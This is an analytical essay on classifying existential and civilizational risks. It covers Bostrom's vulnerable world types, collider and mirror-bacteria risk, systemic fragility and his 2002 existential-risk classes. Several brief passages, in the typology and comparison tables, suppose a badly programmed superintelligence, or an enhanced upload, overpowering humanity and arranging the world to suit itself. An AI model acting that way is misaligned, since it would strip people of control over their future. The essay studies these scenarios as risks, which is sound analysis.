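One collider study put the risk from strangelets at the Brookhaven machine below two in a billion per year, in an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of being wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the LHC reviewers, spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the LHC would cause a black-hole disaster. Human reasoning is not reliable enough to support such a low number as an overall estimate.

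The cosmic-ray argument also had a flaw. Even if collisions destroyed most planets, every observer would be living on one that had survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, five years after the Brookhaven collider began running. They corrected the argument by using the Earth's age. If such disasters were common, most observers should find themselves on planets that formed early in the universe's history, but the Earth formed fairly late. They calculated that the risk was below one in a trillion per year.

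This history supports Ord and colleagues on how often arguments fail. The flaw was serious, but correcting it revealed no danger, which exposes the weakest part of their method. Their result depends heavily on P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument is wrong, and they admit that people have very little idea what value to give it. In the table, reducing this number from one in a thousand to one in a million almost removes the problem. Jaffe and colleagues would presumably choose a very low value, since they thought that several independent theoretical arguments would have to fail together.

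Ord and colleagues reply that if society would accept a risk of 1,000 expected deaths, and a disaster would kill the 6.5 billion people then alive, the total risk must stay below about one in 6.5 million. If the safety argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw, P(X|not A), would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They see no good argument for assuming so low a figure, and conclude that the 2008 safety report should not be the final word.

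Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning would not forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. There is no known way for a pencil to destroy the world, they say, so refusing to drop it seems just as likely to cause disaster as dropping it, and the two risks cancel out. They also accept that their own paper might be mistaken. Even with a 90 per cent chance that the report's figure should stand, the estimated risk would rise from one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

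It therefore helps to find a second argument that does not share the weaknesses of the first. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In the original example, this would reduce the total risk to about two in a billion. The LHC review uses separate arguments about evaporation, electric charge and dense stars, but they are not fully independent because they all rely on physicists' understanding of how matter behaves.

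### Looking for hidden risks in advance

Safety studies like these begin once somebody has noticed a possible danger, but Ćirković's proposed map of technologies would start earlier. He compares drawing it up to repairing a car. A modern car has tens of thousands of parts, and a driver may have no idea which has failed, but a good mechanic has a rough mental map of what each group of parts does and which ones wear out.

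Part of the map would come from "exploratory engineering", the study of what future engineers could plausibly build within known physics. Other parts would come from expert surveys, patent analysis and computer models that rank technologies on several uncertain criteria at once. Ćirković answers the objection that the problem is too complex by arguing that experts have often been wrong when they declared things impossible. The philosopher Auguste Comte, for example, wrongly thought nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of the stars.

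The comparison with a mechanic is less encouraging than Ćirković suggests, because mechanics learn from cars that have broken down, and nobody has examined a civilization that destroyed itself with a new invention. A map would also have the same gaps as existing science. It could show the dangers that follow from known principles, but a map from 1954 would have left out the danger of lithium-7, which the bomb's designers didn't know about.

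Mirror bacteria are a good example of a danger that mapping can find. Many biological molecules have a left-handed and a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves. In all known life, the sugars in DNA are right-handed and the amino acids in proteins are left-handed. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. According to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* in December 2024 that such organisms could endanger living things, and researchers around the world then took up the warning. Immune systems recognize many invaders by the shape of their molecules and might miss a mirror bacterium. Natural predators and viruses might also be unable to attack it, so it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

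Some of the scientists who signed the warning had been working toward mirror cells. They had harmless reasons, since mirror molecules might lead to longer-lasting medicines and help explain how life works. If nobody had examined the risk, a well-coordinated world could easily have paid for the research and released the organism by accident. If the fears are correct, that would have been a Type-0 disaster. The fears are untested because nobody has made a mirror bacterium.

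The warning has changed opinion faster than it has produced firm controls. In 2025 the synthetic biologist John Glass told *Nature* that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life would be a very bad idea. Ireland, who quotes him in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026), reports that preventing it is still proving difficult. Research on mirror molecules has legitimate uses, and scientists have to decide where to draw the line between useful chemistry and dangerous biology. In *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (2026), Cara describes a campaign by some scientists to ban or heavily restrict the work. Nield reports in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (2026) that by November 2026 there was also a possible way to detect mirror life. Detection would help with containment but would not by itself stop an infection.

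Bostrom expects the risk of accidental devastation to be negligible for most inventions, but thinks it could be significant for those that disturb nature in a new way or create unprecedented conditions. By this criterion, colliders raise fairly little concern because cosmic rays already cause similar collisions in nature, while mirror bacteria are more worrying because their release into the wild would have no natural precedent.

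There may be less time for such checks in the future. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, too fast for institutions to learn by trial and error. They expect progress to accelerate most in fields that depend on reasoning or simulation, and less where experiments are slow or expensive. AI might therefore catch many calculation errors, but safety arguments might still lack an "experimental foundation", as the ignition report did.

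### Caution by the first actor

For Type-0 vulnerabilities, Bostrom recommends greater caution by whoever could use the technology first. For a collider, this could mean delaying the experiment until separate groups have checked the calculations. Ord and colleagues suggest having one team assess the risk and another try to show that the danger is real. Bostrom warns that an assessment lowers the risk only if it leads somebody to act. It can even raise the risk by revealing something dangerous. For example, a published map of the worst technologies could guide members of the apocalyptic residual.

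One actor's caution also fails if less careful actors soon gain access to the same technology. Suppose ten laboratories could each run an experiment that would destroy the world, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the experiment is safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 65 per cent, and with twenty laboratories it is 88 per cent. When many well-intentioned people can each act alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone, a problem that Bostrom and two colleagues call the "unilateralist's curse".

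The ten laboratories could protect themselves by agreeing to run the experiment only if a majority judged it safe. If their errors were independent, at least six would be wrong in only about one in 7,000 cases. Bostrom therefore thinks stronger global governance may be necessary where people take excessive risks for private profit or prestige.

Governance helps much less in the pure form of Type-0, where every laboratory relies on the same mistaken theory. All ten laboratories would vote to proceed, and a world government with the same advisers would also approve the experiment. Bostrom acknowledges that leaders with much greater powers of surveillance might be either more or less prone to such foolish decisions. He also doubts that people should want more caution in general, rather than only where the worst outcome is a global disaster.

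## How to tell the types apart, and what the scheme leaves out

Bostrom defines the four types but gives no procedure for classifying a new danger. His definitions imply one, which the following questions reconstruct. The order of the questions is not Bostrom's, since he introduces Type-0 last and never ranks the types.

1. Would the disaster have happened even if everyone involved had meant well and coordinated adequately? If so, it is Type-0.
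2. If not, does it depend on people with unusual motives, who would cause mass destruction even at high cost to themselves? If so, it is Type-1.
3. If ordinary motives are enough, can a single actor do the damage? If so, it is Type-2a. If it takes a great many actors who each do a little, it is Type-2b.

The questions apply only to a technology that makes devastation extremely likely while the semi-anarchic default condition lasts. "Moderately easy nukes" may not meet that requirement, in which case they have no type.

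The first test has to be whether coordination would have prevented the disaster. Intentions can't separate Type-0, Type-2a and Type-2b, because nobody needs to want the disaster in any of them. In "Castle Bravissimo", for example, a known 1 per cent risk makes the case Type-2a because a united world would have waited.

The numbering is only partly systematic. The zero fits Bostrom's description of Type-0 as the limiting case of Type-1, with no ill-intentioned actors, but Type-2a and Type-2b don't require ill-intentioned actors either. The numbers also don't measure severity, likelihood or how many people take part.

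The definitions of Types 0 and 1 refer to "some technology", while those of Types 2a and 2b refer to "some level of technology". The broader wording suits Types 2a and 2b because incentives usually depend on several inventions together. For example, a device for tracking submarines creates a reason to attack only if the attacker also has missiles.

### One pathogen, several types

The same invention can change type as it spreads. Suppose scientists engineer a virus that could kill billions of people, and at first only a few governments can make it. If no vaccine exists, a government that released the virus would kill its own citizens too, so it would have the ability to devastate civilization but little incentive to do so. If one government could secretly vaccinate its population, the virus would become a Type-2a vulnerability, because an attack would be much safer for that government and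 rivals who suspected this might decide to strike first. Bostrom lists biological weapons among the technologies that might one day produce a version of "safe first strike".

Next, suppose 50,000 scientists in 500 laboratories learn to make the virus. If one person in a million would release it deliberately, the chance that at least one of them would do so is about 5 per cent, which is alarming but not "extremely likely". Accidents could be the greater danger. If each laboratory had a 0.5 per cent chance of a leak each year, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 92 per cent.

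The type of such an accident depends on what the scientists knew. If they had reasonably but wrongly concluded that the virus could not spread between people, the disaster would be Type-0. If they knew the danger and carried on because each laboratory feared that another would publish first, it would be closer to Type-2a. The laboratory would have the power to devastate civilization, even though a university laboratory is not a powerful actor in the usual sense.

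Finally, the method becomes simple enough for anyone with basic training. Millions of people could then use it, and somebody in the apocalyptic residual almost certainly would, which makes the vulnerability Type-1. The governments would still have the virus, so the Type-2a danger could remain. The two dangers need different responses, because a treaty between governments would not stop a lone attacker and closer policing of citizens would not restrain a government.

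A type describes a situation, including who has the technology and what they know about it. Calling biotechnology "a Type-1 technology" overlooks the years when other dangers, which need different remedies, may matter more.

### Cases between the types

Some cases fall between the types even when the facts are clear. One is the extortionist in "easy nukes", whom Bostrom compares with the hackers who have disabled city services for ransom. The nuclear extortionist wants money, which is an ordinary motive, but is unusual in being willing to run enormous personal risks for it.

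Now suppose that a new technology removed those risks, so that anyone could threaten a city anonymously, collect the money and never be caught. Many ordinary criminals might be tempted, and some would carry out their threats. The definitions have no clear place for many actors who each do great harm for ordinary reasons. Their motives are too common for Type-1. On a strict reading, Type-2a is also ruled out because no single criminal could devastate civilization, and destroying a city is far too harmful to be the "slightly damaging action" of Type-2b. The remedy would probably resemble the one for Type-1, since states could not identify attackers afterwards and would have to stop them beforehand.

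Bostrom's special case of regimes that kill their own people has a similar problem. He classes it as Type-2a, although the regimes reach the threshold only jointly. His other Type-2a cases involve a single actor who can cause the devastation alone, so this one fits only if the type also covers a few actors who each do a large share of the damage. It is unclear how many actors count as "a few". If twenty governments each caused 5 per cent of a disaster, no single government would be decisive, but each one's share would still be significant.

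This last ambiguity does little practical harm, because Bostrom prescribes global governance for both types. Misclassifying the extortion case is more serious, because someone who treated it as Type-2a might seek a treaty when policing was needed.

### Fragility without a black ball

A complete scheme would also have to cover dangers that no particular invention creates. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), David Manheim proposes a fifth possibility, in which white and gray balls accumulate until civilization depends on so many connected systems that a shock can bring them all down. He first described it in a December 2018 draft, *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World*. He hypothesizes that if technological development continues indefinitely, fragility will increase until a shock large enough for complete collapse becomes almost certain.

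Manheim starts with a simple model. Suppose a system needs all of its *N* parts, and part *i* fails independently with probability *F*ᵢ. The chance that the system fails is then

1 − (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *F*₂) … (1 − *F*ₙ).

A system with ten parts that each have a 1 per cent chance of failure has a 9.6 per cent chance of failing, and one with a hundred such parts has a 63 per cent chance.

A traditional farm needed a family, a blacksmith and draft animals, and could often borrow from its neighbors when something went wrong. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialized computer chips and remote servers, and the loss of any of these can affect many farms at once. Farmers cannot easily return to older methods because they have discarded the equipment, and the workers who understood it have left.

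Shared dependencies are often hard to see. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that their suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from one factory, which had shut down. Manheim also cites research on consumer goods, health care and manufacturing firms, in which 12 to 13 per cent of direct suppliers depended on the same supplier further up the supply chain. Moderate spending on safety can make matters worse, because if failures become rare, engineers keep adding connections, and the eventual failure affects a larger system.

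Bostrom mentions a biological parallel in a note, though for a different purpose. Some species adapt so closely to a narrow niche that they lose traits they would need elsewhere, and then die out when conditions change.

Much of this fits Type-2b. A firm that cuts its spare capacity keeps the savings, while other firms and their customers bear part of the risk. Manheim himself calls resilience a public good and compares the problem to Bostrom's treatment of climate change. But the usual Type-2b remedy is to tax or punish the harmful action, and Manheim assumes that dangerous dependencies are hard to identify. A regulator who could not find them would not know what to tax. If nobody could have found them, even a well-coordinated world would have built the same fragile system, and its collapse would look like Type-0.

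The four types can therefore cover Manheim's hypothesis if it is split into visible and hidden fragility. But neither half points to his main remedy, investing in technologies that make systems more resilient. He agrees with Bostrom that global governance and restrictions on technology could help, but sees little use for preventive policing or narrowing the range of people's motives.

Manheim regards a fragile world as one kind of vulnerable world, so he is extending Bostrom's theory. He also points out that proving the urn holds no black ball would not necessarily refute the hypothesis as stated, because it refers to a "set of capabilities". He is right, and this is the best argument for treating fragility as more than a minor addition to the four types.

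The claim that collapse is inevitable is much less secure. It assumes that at least one critical system, such as agriculture, keeps trading resilience for efficiency, that resources don't become abundant enough to make backups cheap, and that engineers don't become good at finding weak points. Manheim says the hypothesis fails if any of these assumptions is false. Computer networks already show that engineers can make a complex system robust when they try. His examples establish that failures can spread in surprising ways, but in one of them, a pigment shortage, the car industry survived.

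### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Manheim's collapse still begins with a shock, and the shock may be small. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, build a different classification around this point. They borrow a formula from disaster research:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure.

A hazard is the external threat, vulnerability is a weakness in society that lets the threat do damage, and exposure is the contact between them. An earthquake is a hazard, but it becomes a serious risk only if it might strike buildings or institutions that could fail in an earthquake of that size. The formula is a way of organizing research, since nobody has units for measuring the three factors.

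Liu and colleagues object that researchers have concentrated on hazards large enough to cause an existential catastrophe by themselves, when a modest hazard could also cause one if society were fragile enough. They call such slow or undramatic disasters "boring apocalypses" and sort the underlying weaknesses by how they arose.

| Class of vulnerability | Where the weakness comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
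| Ontological | Human existence itself | People need a steady supply of food, water and air |
| Passive | Failure to act | Nobody has built a defense against asteroids |
| Active | Careless or badly directed action | Much of the world depends on uniform crops that one disease could destroy |
| Intentional | A deliberate choice | Nuclear forces stand ready to launch on a warning that may be false |

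The nuclear example shows why the last class is useful. The economist Kenneth Boulding argued that nuclear weapons would not deter anybody if they had no chance of going off. On this view, governments knowingly accept some risk of accidental war as part of deterrence. Bostrom's types would cover the incentive to launch but not this decision to keep the system dangerous.

Liu and colleagues use "vulnerability" for one component of a risk, while Bostrom uses it for the whole dangerous situation. In their terms, a new technology in Bostrom's scheme is a hazard, and the semi-anarchic default condition is a vulnerability. They list the lack of effective global institutions as a passive vulnerability and the existence of people who want to kill everyone as an intentional one. Bostrom's proposals for stabilization change society and leave the hazard in place. Their complaint about research that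 looks only at hazards therefore applies better to the earlier work they were criticizing than to his 2019 paper.

Bostrom's types describe weaknesses in how societies control people, but not how well societies withstand damage. The same pathogen might kill 5 per cent of humanity if hospitals and food supplies held up, and 20 per cent if they collapsed. In his scheme, this difference matters only for whether the harm would reach the threshold for devastation.

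Adding the other factors would make the scheme harder to use. Liu and colleagues admit that the line between active and passive vulnerabilities is thin. They also put misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human interests, among the intentional vulnerabilities, although most developers presumably don't want it. Their approach has still proved useful elsewhere. *What could go wrong?* describes a 2023 report for the UN's disaster-risk office on hazards that could escalate when combined with certain vulnerabilities and exposures.

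### Disasters from nature and from outsiders

Bostrom deliberately leaves out natural hazards, such as a barrage of meteors already on course for the Earth. The types could include them only by dropping the requirement that a technology create the danger. That would be a serious drawback, because new technology is often the remedy for natural hazards. A general slowdown in invention might delay a black ball, but it would also delay the ability to deflect a meteor.

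Bostrom recognizes that this exclusion could affect the final judgment. Under what he calls the "bleeding world hypothesis", the world is already losing a great deal of value even without any new invention, for instance because people are dying of old age. Someone who accepts that hypothesis might reasonably tolerate more technological risk to end the losses sooner.

Destruction by another civilization's inventions is easier to fit into the scheme if the whole world counts as a single civilization. European conquest of the Americas then resembles Type-2a, because rulers and settlers had ordinary reasons to seize land and wealth. The epidemics they brought were closer to Type-0, since nobody yet understood how germs spread. But measuring the deaths against the world's population understates the loss to the Americas. If the Americas held 60 million of the world's 500 million people in 1500,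 and nine in ten of them died, the toll was about 11 per cent of humanity. That falls below Bostrom's threshold, although conquest and disease destroyed whole societies.

This exclusion matters less today because societies are so closely connected, but it still matters if the outsiders come from another planet. Liu and colleagues include hostile aliens among their examples, along with attempts to send messages to them. If such a message led to an invasion, the sender's mistake could count as Type-0 in Bostrom's scheme. The scheme would not cover the invaders' motives, because the default condition assumes a "recognizably human" range of motives.

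Destructive machines raise the same difficulty. The types can apply to the people who build or release a machine, but the machine itself counts as a mechanism, like a virus. An AI agent that pursues its own goals may not fit that description.

### Oppression without mass death

A regime could enslave most of humanity for centuries without meeting either of Bostrom's thresholds for devastation, as long as fewer than 15 per cent of people died and the economy kept growing. Ćirković suggests that future technology might also distort public discussion far more thoroughly than deepfakes do now. That could ruin a society without first killing many people or reducing its output.

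The causes of lasting oppression fit the existing types fairly well, but Bostrom's measure of harm excludes it. Rulers who used new technology to make themselves impossible to remove would resemble the powerful actors of Type-2a. People might also gradually accept surveillance because each device was convenient, which Bostrom considers plausible, and the result would resemble Type-2b.

Bostrom's alternative version of the hypothesis, which sets the threshold at existential catastrophe, would include oppression that permanently ruined humanity's prospects. But it would exclude a nuclear war that killed a billion people and from which civilization recovered. Changing the threshold so that either disaster could meet it seems sensible, especially since his remedies for Type-1 and Type-2a vulnerabilities could themselves make lasting oppression more likely.

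### How likely is "extremely likely"?

A more general objection is that the definitions are too vague to diagnose a real case. Bostrom gives no number for "extremely likely" and sets no time limit. A constant 10 per cent annual risk of devastation would reach a cumulative 99 per cent in 44 years. A 1 per cent risk would take about 460 years, and a 0.1 per cent risk about 4,600. If "at some point" allows any length of time, almost any persistent danger counts. Bostrom seems to have a shorter period in mind, since he expects "moderately easy bio-doom" to destroy civilization within a few years.

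The definitions differ in how likely devastation must be. Type-1 requires that it be extremely likely, and Type-0 that it be the default outcome. Type-2a requires only that powerful actors have the ability to cause devastation and face incentives to use it. A rivalry could therefore meet the definition of Type-2a even if the chance of war were low, but such a rivalry would do little to support the vulnerable world hypothesis.

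"Default outcome" is hard to apply to Type-0 because Bostrom also says that the disaster must come from bad luck. Suppose a collider had a real one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the Earth and did so. That would be terrible luck, but destruction would not be the default outcome of building the machine. It would be the default outcome if physicists had overlooked a process that made destruction certain. Only the second case fits the definition, and nobody could identify it in time, because a risk that somebody has recognized is no longer hidden.

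Nielsen doubts that the hypothesis is testable in the usual sense. Even if somebody invented a cheap device that wiped out humanity, this would not prove that the disaster had been nearly inevitable. A technology's danger also depends on the other technologies around it, so anyone diagnosing a vulnerability has to consider a set of technologies and institutions, most of which may not yet exist.

Tabarrok suspects that the case for surveillance depends too much on how Type-1 is defined. He argues that worldwide surveillance is neither necessary nor sufficient to deal with a Type-1 vulnerability, unless the definition trivially assumes that it is. He is partly right, since a technology with an effective antidote may not qualify as Type-1 at all. But the definition doesn't guarantee that surveillance would work, because devastation might remain extremely likely even if every state watched its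 citizens closely. Changing people's motives is also another way to leave the default condition.

The vagueness is a bigger problem for the hypothesis than for the types. An analyst can often tell that a danger comes from rivalry between states, and look for ways to reduce it, without knowing whether devastation is 20 or 99 per cent likely. But deciding whether the world is vulnerable requires a probability, a period and a description of the institutions in place. One might ask, for example, whether there is at least a 90 per cent chance of devastation within 50 years under present treaties and policing. A constant risk would need to be about 4.5 per cent a year to reach that threshold. Lundgren's lower estimate for nuclear war gives only 48 per cent over 50 years. Even if every such war caused devastation, the risk at that rate would pass 90 per cent only over a longer period, such as two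 centuries.

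## From kinds of outcome in 2002 to kinds of cause in 2019

A disaster of any of the four types might kill 15 per cent of humanity or all of it. Bostrom's earlier classification, in *Existential Risks* (2002), separated these outcomes by sorting disasters according to what would be left of humanity's future afterwards. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) dates the academic study of existential risk from the 2002 article, though some discussion came earlier.

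### Scope and intensity

Bostrom first compared risks on two scales, scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group at risk, and intensity is how badly the harm would affect each member. People can recover from an endurable harm or at least cope with it. A terminal harm kills its victims or permanently ruins their lives, so even a life sentence in prison counts as terminal.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
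|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

An existential risk is both global and terminal. Bostrom's 2002 article defines it as the risk of a disaster that would wipe out all intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A disaster is endurable, however large, if humanity could eventually recover from it. Bostrom's examples were a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade. He also thought that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would not be an existential disaster.

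According to Torres's *A New Typology of Risks* (2015), Bostrom and Ćirković described existential risks in a 2008 book as "transgenerational" in scope. The new word made it clearer that the victims include people not yet born.

### Four ways of losing the future

Bostrom divided existential risks into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers, names taken partly from T. S. Eliot's line that the world ends "not with a bang but a whimper". The definitions depend on the idea of posthumanity, a society whose members have used technology to gain much greater abilities and much longer lives.

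| 2002 class | What happens | Examples | Closest class in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate | Nuclear war, an engineered virus | Human extinction |
| Crunch | Human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity | Exhausted resources, a world government that halts progress | Permanent stagnation |
| Shriek | Posthumanity arrives, but in a form that achieves very little of what is possible and desirable | A repressive global regime, rule by a single enhanced mind | Flawed realization |
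| Whimper | A posthuman civilization gradually and irreversibly loses almost everything people value | Competition that erodes human values, slow conquest by aliens | Subsequent ruination |

Shrieks are the hardest to identify, because recognizing one requires a view about what is desirable. One of the article's examples is an "upload", a human mind copied from a brain into a computer. The upload makes itself faster and cleverer until it can overpower everyone else, then arranges the world to suit itself. Civilization might be richer than ever, but it would reflect one person's preferences.

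The main whimper scenario involves competition among uploads and machine minds, which could evolve far faster than people because they could copy themselves almost instantly. Those that spent resources on unproductive activities, such as play, would lose ground to those that spent everything on growth. The less productive minds would own a shrinking share of total resources even if property rights were secure, and might disappear if those rights were weak. A society could protect them by taxing the others, but societies without such a tax would then outcompete it.

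Bostrom revised the classes in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He replaced posthumanity with "technological maturity", a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest achievable. Humanity could die out before reaching maturity (extinction), survive without ever reaching it (permanent stagnation), reach it in an irreparably bad form (flawed realization), or reach it with good prospects and then lose them (subsequent ruination).

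The 2013 classes match the older ones closely but not exactly. For example, if humanity slowly died out through falling fertility, the disaster would be too gradual to be a bang, and it could not be a crunch because human life would not continue. Under the 2013 definitions, it counts as extinction.

### The 25 per cent estimate

Bostrom wrote in 2002 that setting the probability of an existential disaster "lower than 25% would be misguided", and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He called the figure a subjective opinion and gave no calculation for it.

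Bostrom described two ways to estimate the overall risk. The direct way is to estimate the probability of each disaster and combine the results, while the indirect way uses general facts about the world, such as the absence of any sign of alien civilizations. That absence suggests that at least one step between a lifeless planet and a civilization that spreads through space is extremely improbable. If that step is still ahead of humanity, most civilizations may destroy themselves, but if humanity has already passed it, the absence is no cause for alarm. He thought the evidence from biology was consistent with humanity having already passed it, so the argument provided little information about the actual risk.

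The estimate also has no time limit. A 25 per cent risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.29 per cent a year, but over a thousand years it is about 0.03 per cent. The figure does not measure the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, because it includes disasters that no invention causes and excludes devastation from which humanity recovers.

### The same disasters in both schemes

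The 2002 classes describe how humanity loses its future, while the 2019 types describe which abilities and incentives lead to disaster. The table below applies both schemes to ten scenarios from the 2002 article. Several involve molecular nanotechnology, a hypothetical technology for building with individual atoms. It might allow people to build "nanobots", self-copying robots the size of bacteria that could consume or poison all life on Earth.

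| Scenario | 2002 class | 2019 type | Basis for the 2019 placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person releases destructive nanobots | Bang | Type-1 | Inference |
| A nanotechnology arms race ends in war | Bang | Type-2a | Bostrom names this technology as a possible source of such a danger |
| Nanobots escape by accident ("gray goo") | Bang | Type-0, or Type-2a if rivalry made the builders accept a known risk | Inference |
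| A terrorist releases an engineered virus | Bang | Type-1 | Bostrom's own placement |
| Badly programmed superintelligence | Bang or shriek | Type-2a if a race made its developers accept a known risk, Type-0 if they wrongly thought it safe | Bostrom's own placement for the race, inference for Type-0 |
| A physics experiment destroys the Earth | Bang | Type-0 | Bostrom's own placement, for strangelets |
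| Runaway global warming | Bang | Type-2b | Inference from "worse global warming" |
| Resource depletion | Crunch | Type-2b if depletion itself causes the collapse | Inference |
| Competition erodes human values | Whimper | None | Inference |
| Asteroid impact | Bang | None | Bostrom sets natural hazards aside |

The eight bangs include examples of all four types and one disaster that fits none of them. Knowing that a disaster would be a bang therefore gives little guidance on how to prevent it. One person with nanobots or two states in an arms race could end human life, but only the arms race calls for a treaty between the rivals.

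A single type can also lead to several classes of outcome. A nuclear war that began as a "safe first strike" would be a bang if everyone died. It would be a crunch if the survivors could never rebuild, perhaps because earlier generations had used up the easily extracted coal and oil. If they did rebuild, the war would not be an existential disaster, though it could still be civilizational devastation.

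Resource depletion fits Type-2b only in part. Many people each using a little too much could exhaust a resource and cause a collapse, which would match the definition. But Bostrom was also concerned that depletion would prevent recovery after some other catastrophe, making the harm permanent without being its original cause.

The erosion of values has the same structure as Type-2b, since many actors respond to ordinary competitive pressure and the combined result is terrible. But it fits none of the types, because it could happen without anyone dying early and while the economy grew faster than ever, and so meet neither threshold for devastation.

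The two schemes also treat uncertainty differently. In 2002, Bostrom called the first atomic explosion the first human-made existential risk, although physicists now know that it could not have ignited the atmosphere. He counted it as a risk because people at the time had reason to assign the disaster some probability. By the 2019 definition, the explosion was not a Type-0 vulnerability, because the technology did not carry the hidden danger. A lethal process that nobody suspected would be a Type-0 vulnerability, but in the 2002 scheme it could have appeared only under "something unforeseen".

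Some researchers still classify risks by outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates recoverable catastrophe from irreversible collapse, permanent human disempowerment and extinction, and argues that no single scale of damage can replace these distinctions. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord used a third principle, grouping risks by source, such as nuclear weapons, environmental damage and unaligned AI. This makes it easy to divide up research, but it puts a lone terrorist's pathogen and a laboratory accident under the same heading.

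### What the earlier article already contained

Much of the 2019 theory appears in the 2002 article as remarks about particular technologies. Bostrom expected destructive nanobots to be easier to build than a defense against them, which would create a "period of vulnerability". They would also be hard to regulate because, unlike nuclear weapons, they would require no rare isotopes or large factories. In 2019, Bostrom used the same combination of easy destruction and difficult control to define Type-1.

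He also thought that if a laboratory invented a machine that could build almost anything atom by atom, the technology would soon reach "rogue nations", hate groups and perhaps eventually "lone psychopaths". One of them would sooner or later release a destructive nanobot. These actors are an early version of the apocalyptic residual. He expected most governments to accept monitoring and thought the others should face diplomatic pressure and, as a last resort, military force. In 2019 he similarly allowed that a dominant superpower might impose a solution in an emergency.

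Type-2a has a forerunner in the article's account of war between states with nanotechnology. Bostrom distinguished crisis instability, the pressure to strike first, from arms race instability, in which each side has an overriding incentive to build more weapons. He cited an argument that nanotechnology would be worse than nuclear weapons in both respects, and added that predicting an arms race does not prevent it, as the Cold War had shown.

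The 2002 paper also contains the later distinction between accidents and failures of coordination. Engineers could make gray goo extremely unlikely by designing nanobots that need a rare chemical to survive, or that stop working after any mutation. But Bostrom warned that military competition might lead states to give up such precautions, just as nuclear rivals kept missiles on hair-trigger alert. A state might also make its weapons riskier on purpose to frighten an enemy. An accident under those conditions would be closer to Type-2a than to Type-0.

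The article even gives the reason Type-1 and Type-2b vulnerabilities require different levels of enforcement. Bostrom noted that imperfect regulation may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, whereas a single breach could be fatal with self-replicating nanobots.

In 2019 Bostrom turned these separate remarks into a general theory. His 2002 article mentions a world with "lots of autonomous powers and relatively limited surveillance", but only to explain why bans on technology would not hold everywhere. In the later paper he named this situation the semi-anarchic default condition, added the range of human motives, and made it part of the definition of every type except Type-0. He also used incentives to separate Type-2a and Type-2b from Type-1, and lowered the threshold for harm from existential disaster to devastation. The 2019 classification covers fewer kinds of loss than the 2002 scheme,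 but it connects each danger to a remedy much better.

### Choosing what comes first

In both papers, Bostrom proposes differential technological development as a remedy, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. He argued in 2002 that governments probably could not stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people could influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order. In biology, for example, vaccines, protective equipment and sensors should come before new means of attack.

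*Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) traces the term to this article and notes strong recent interest in applying the idea to synthetic biology and superintelligence. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* explains why the order in which technologies are developed may matter more than bans. It starts from Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture", which holds that if research continues, people will eventually obtain every important capability technology can provide. None of the bans Sandberg reviews was completely effective, which gives the conjecture some support. Bans work best when a technology needs large, visible facilities, few people want it, or one authority can make and enforce the decision. A 1995 treaty against blinding laser weapons has largely held, partly because armies showed little interest in them. The US government failed to contain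 strong encryption in the 1990s because software is easy to copy and send abroad.

Sandberg imagines a history in which vaccines came before long ocean voyages, which might have spared the Americas their worst epidemics. The example is a good argument that order matters, but it relies on hindsight, since nobody in 1400 knew enough about disease to recommend that order. The strategy is therefore weakest against Type-0 vulnerabilities, where nobody knows which technology to delay.

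Bostrom answers the argument, common among scientists, that if they don't make a discovery, someone else will. He says a scientist whose work has no effect on when a discovery arrives is wasting time and money. If the work brings the discovery forward by even a month, that month could matter when a technology is dangerous until defenses are ready. He gives laser enrichment of uranium as an example of research to avoid, since slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for easier access to bomb material. But he concedes that better timing cannot solve the problem if attack keeps its advantage over defense even at technological maturity.

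The most contentious application is to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In 2002, Bostrom wanted it to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, because it could help build defenses and shorten the period of vulnerability, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) still expects superintelligence to reduce other dangers, but considers only the interests of people now alive, leaving out the future generations whose loss was central to his reasoning in 2002. If superintelligence raised living people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching it would increase their expected years of life unless the chance of it killing everyone exceeded about 97 per cent.

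Others favor the same strategy partly because it might avoid the stronger government that Bostrom considered in 2019. In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls for technologies that strengthen defense without giving more power to central authorities. He argues that free and decentralized societies do best when defense is easy. It is reasonable to hope that this approach will work against dangers such as pandemics, but it offers little protection where no adequate defense is possible.

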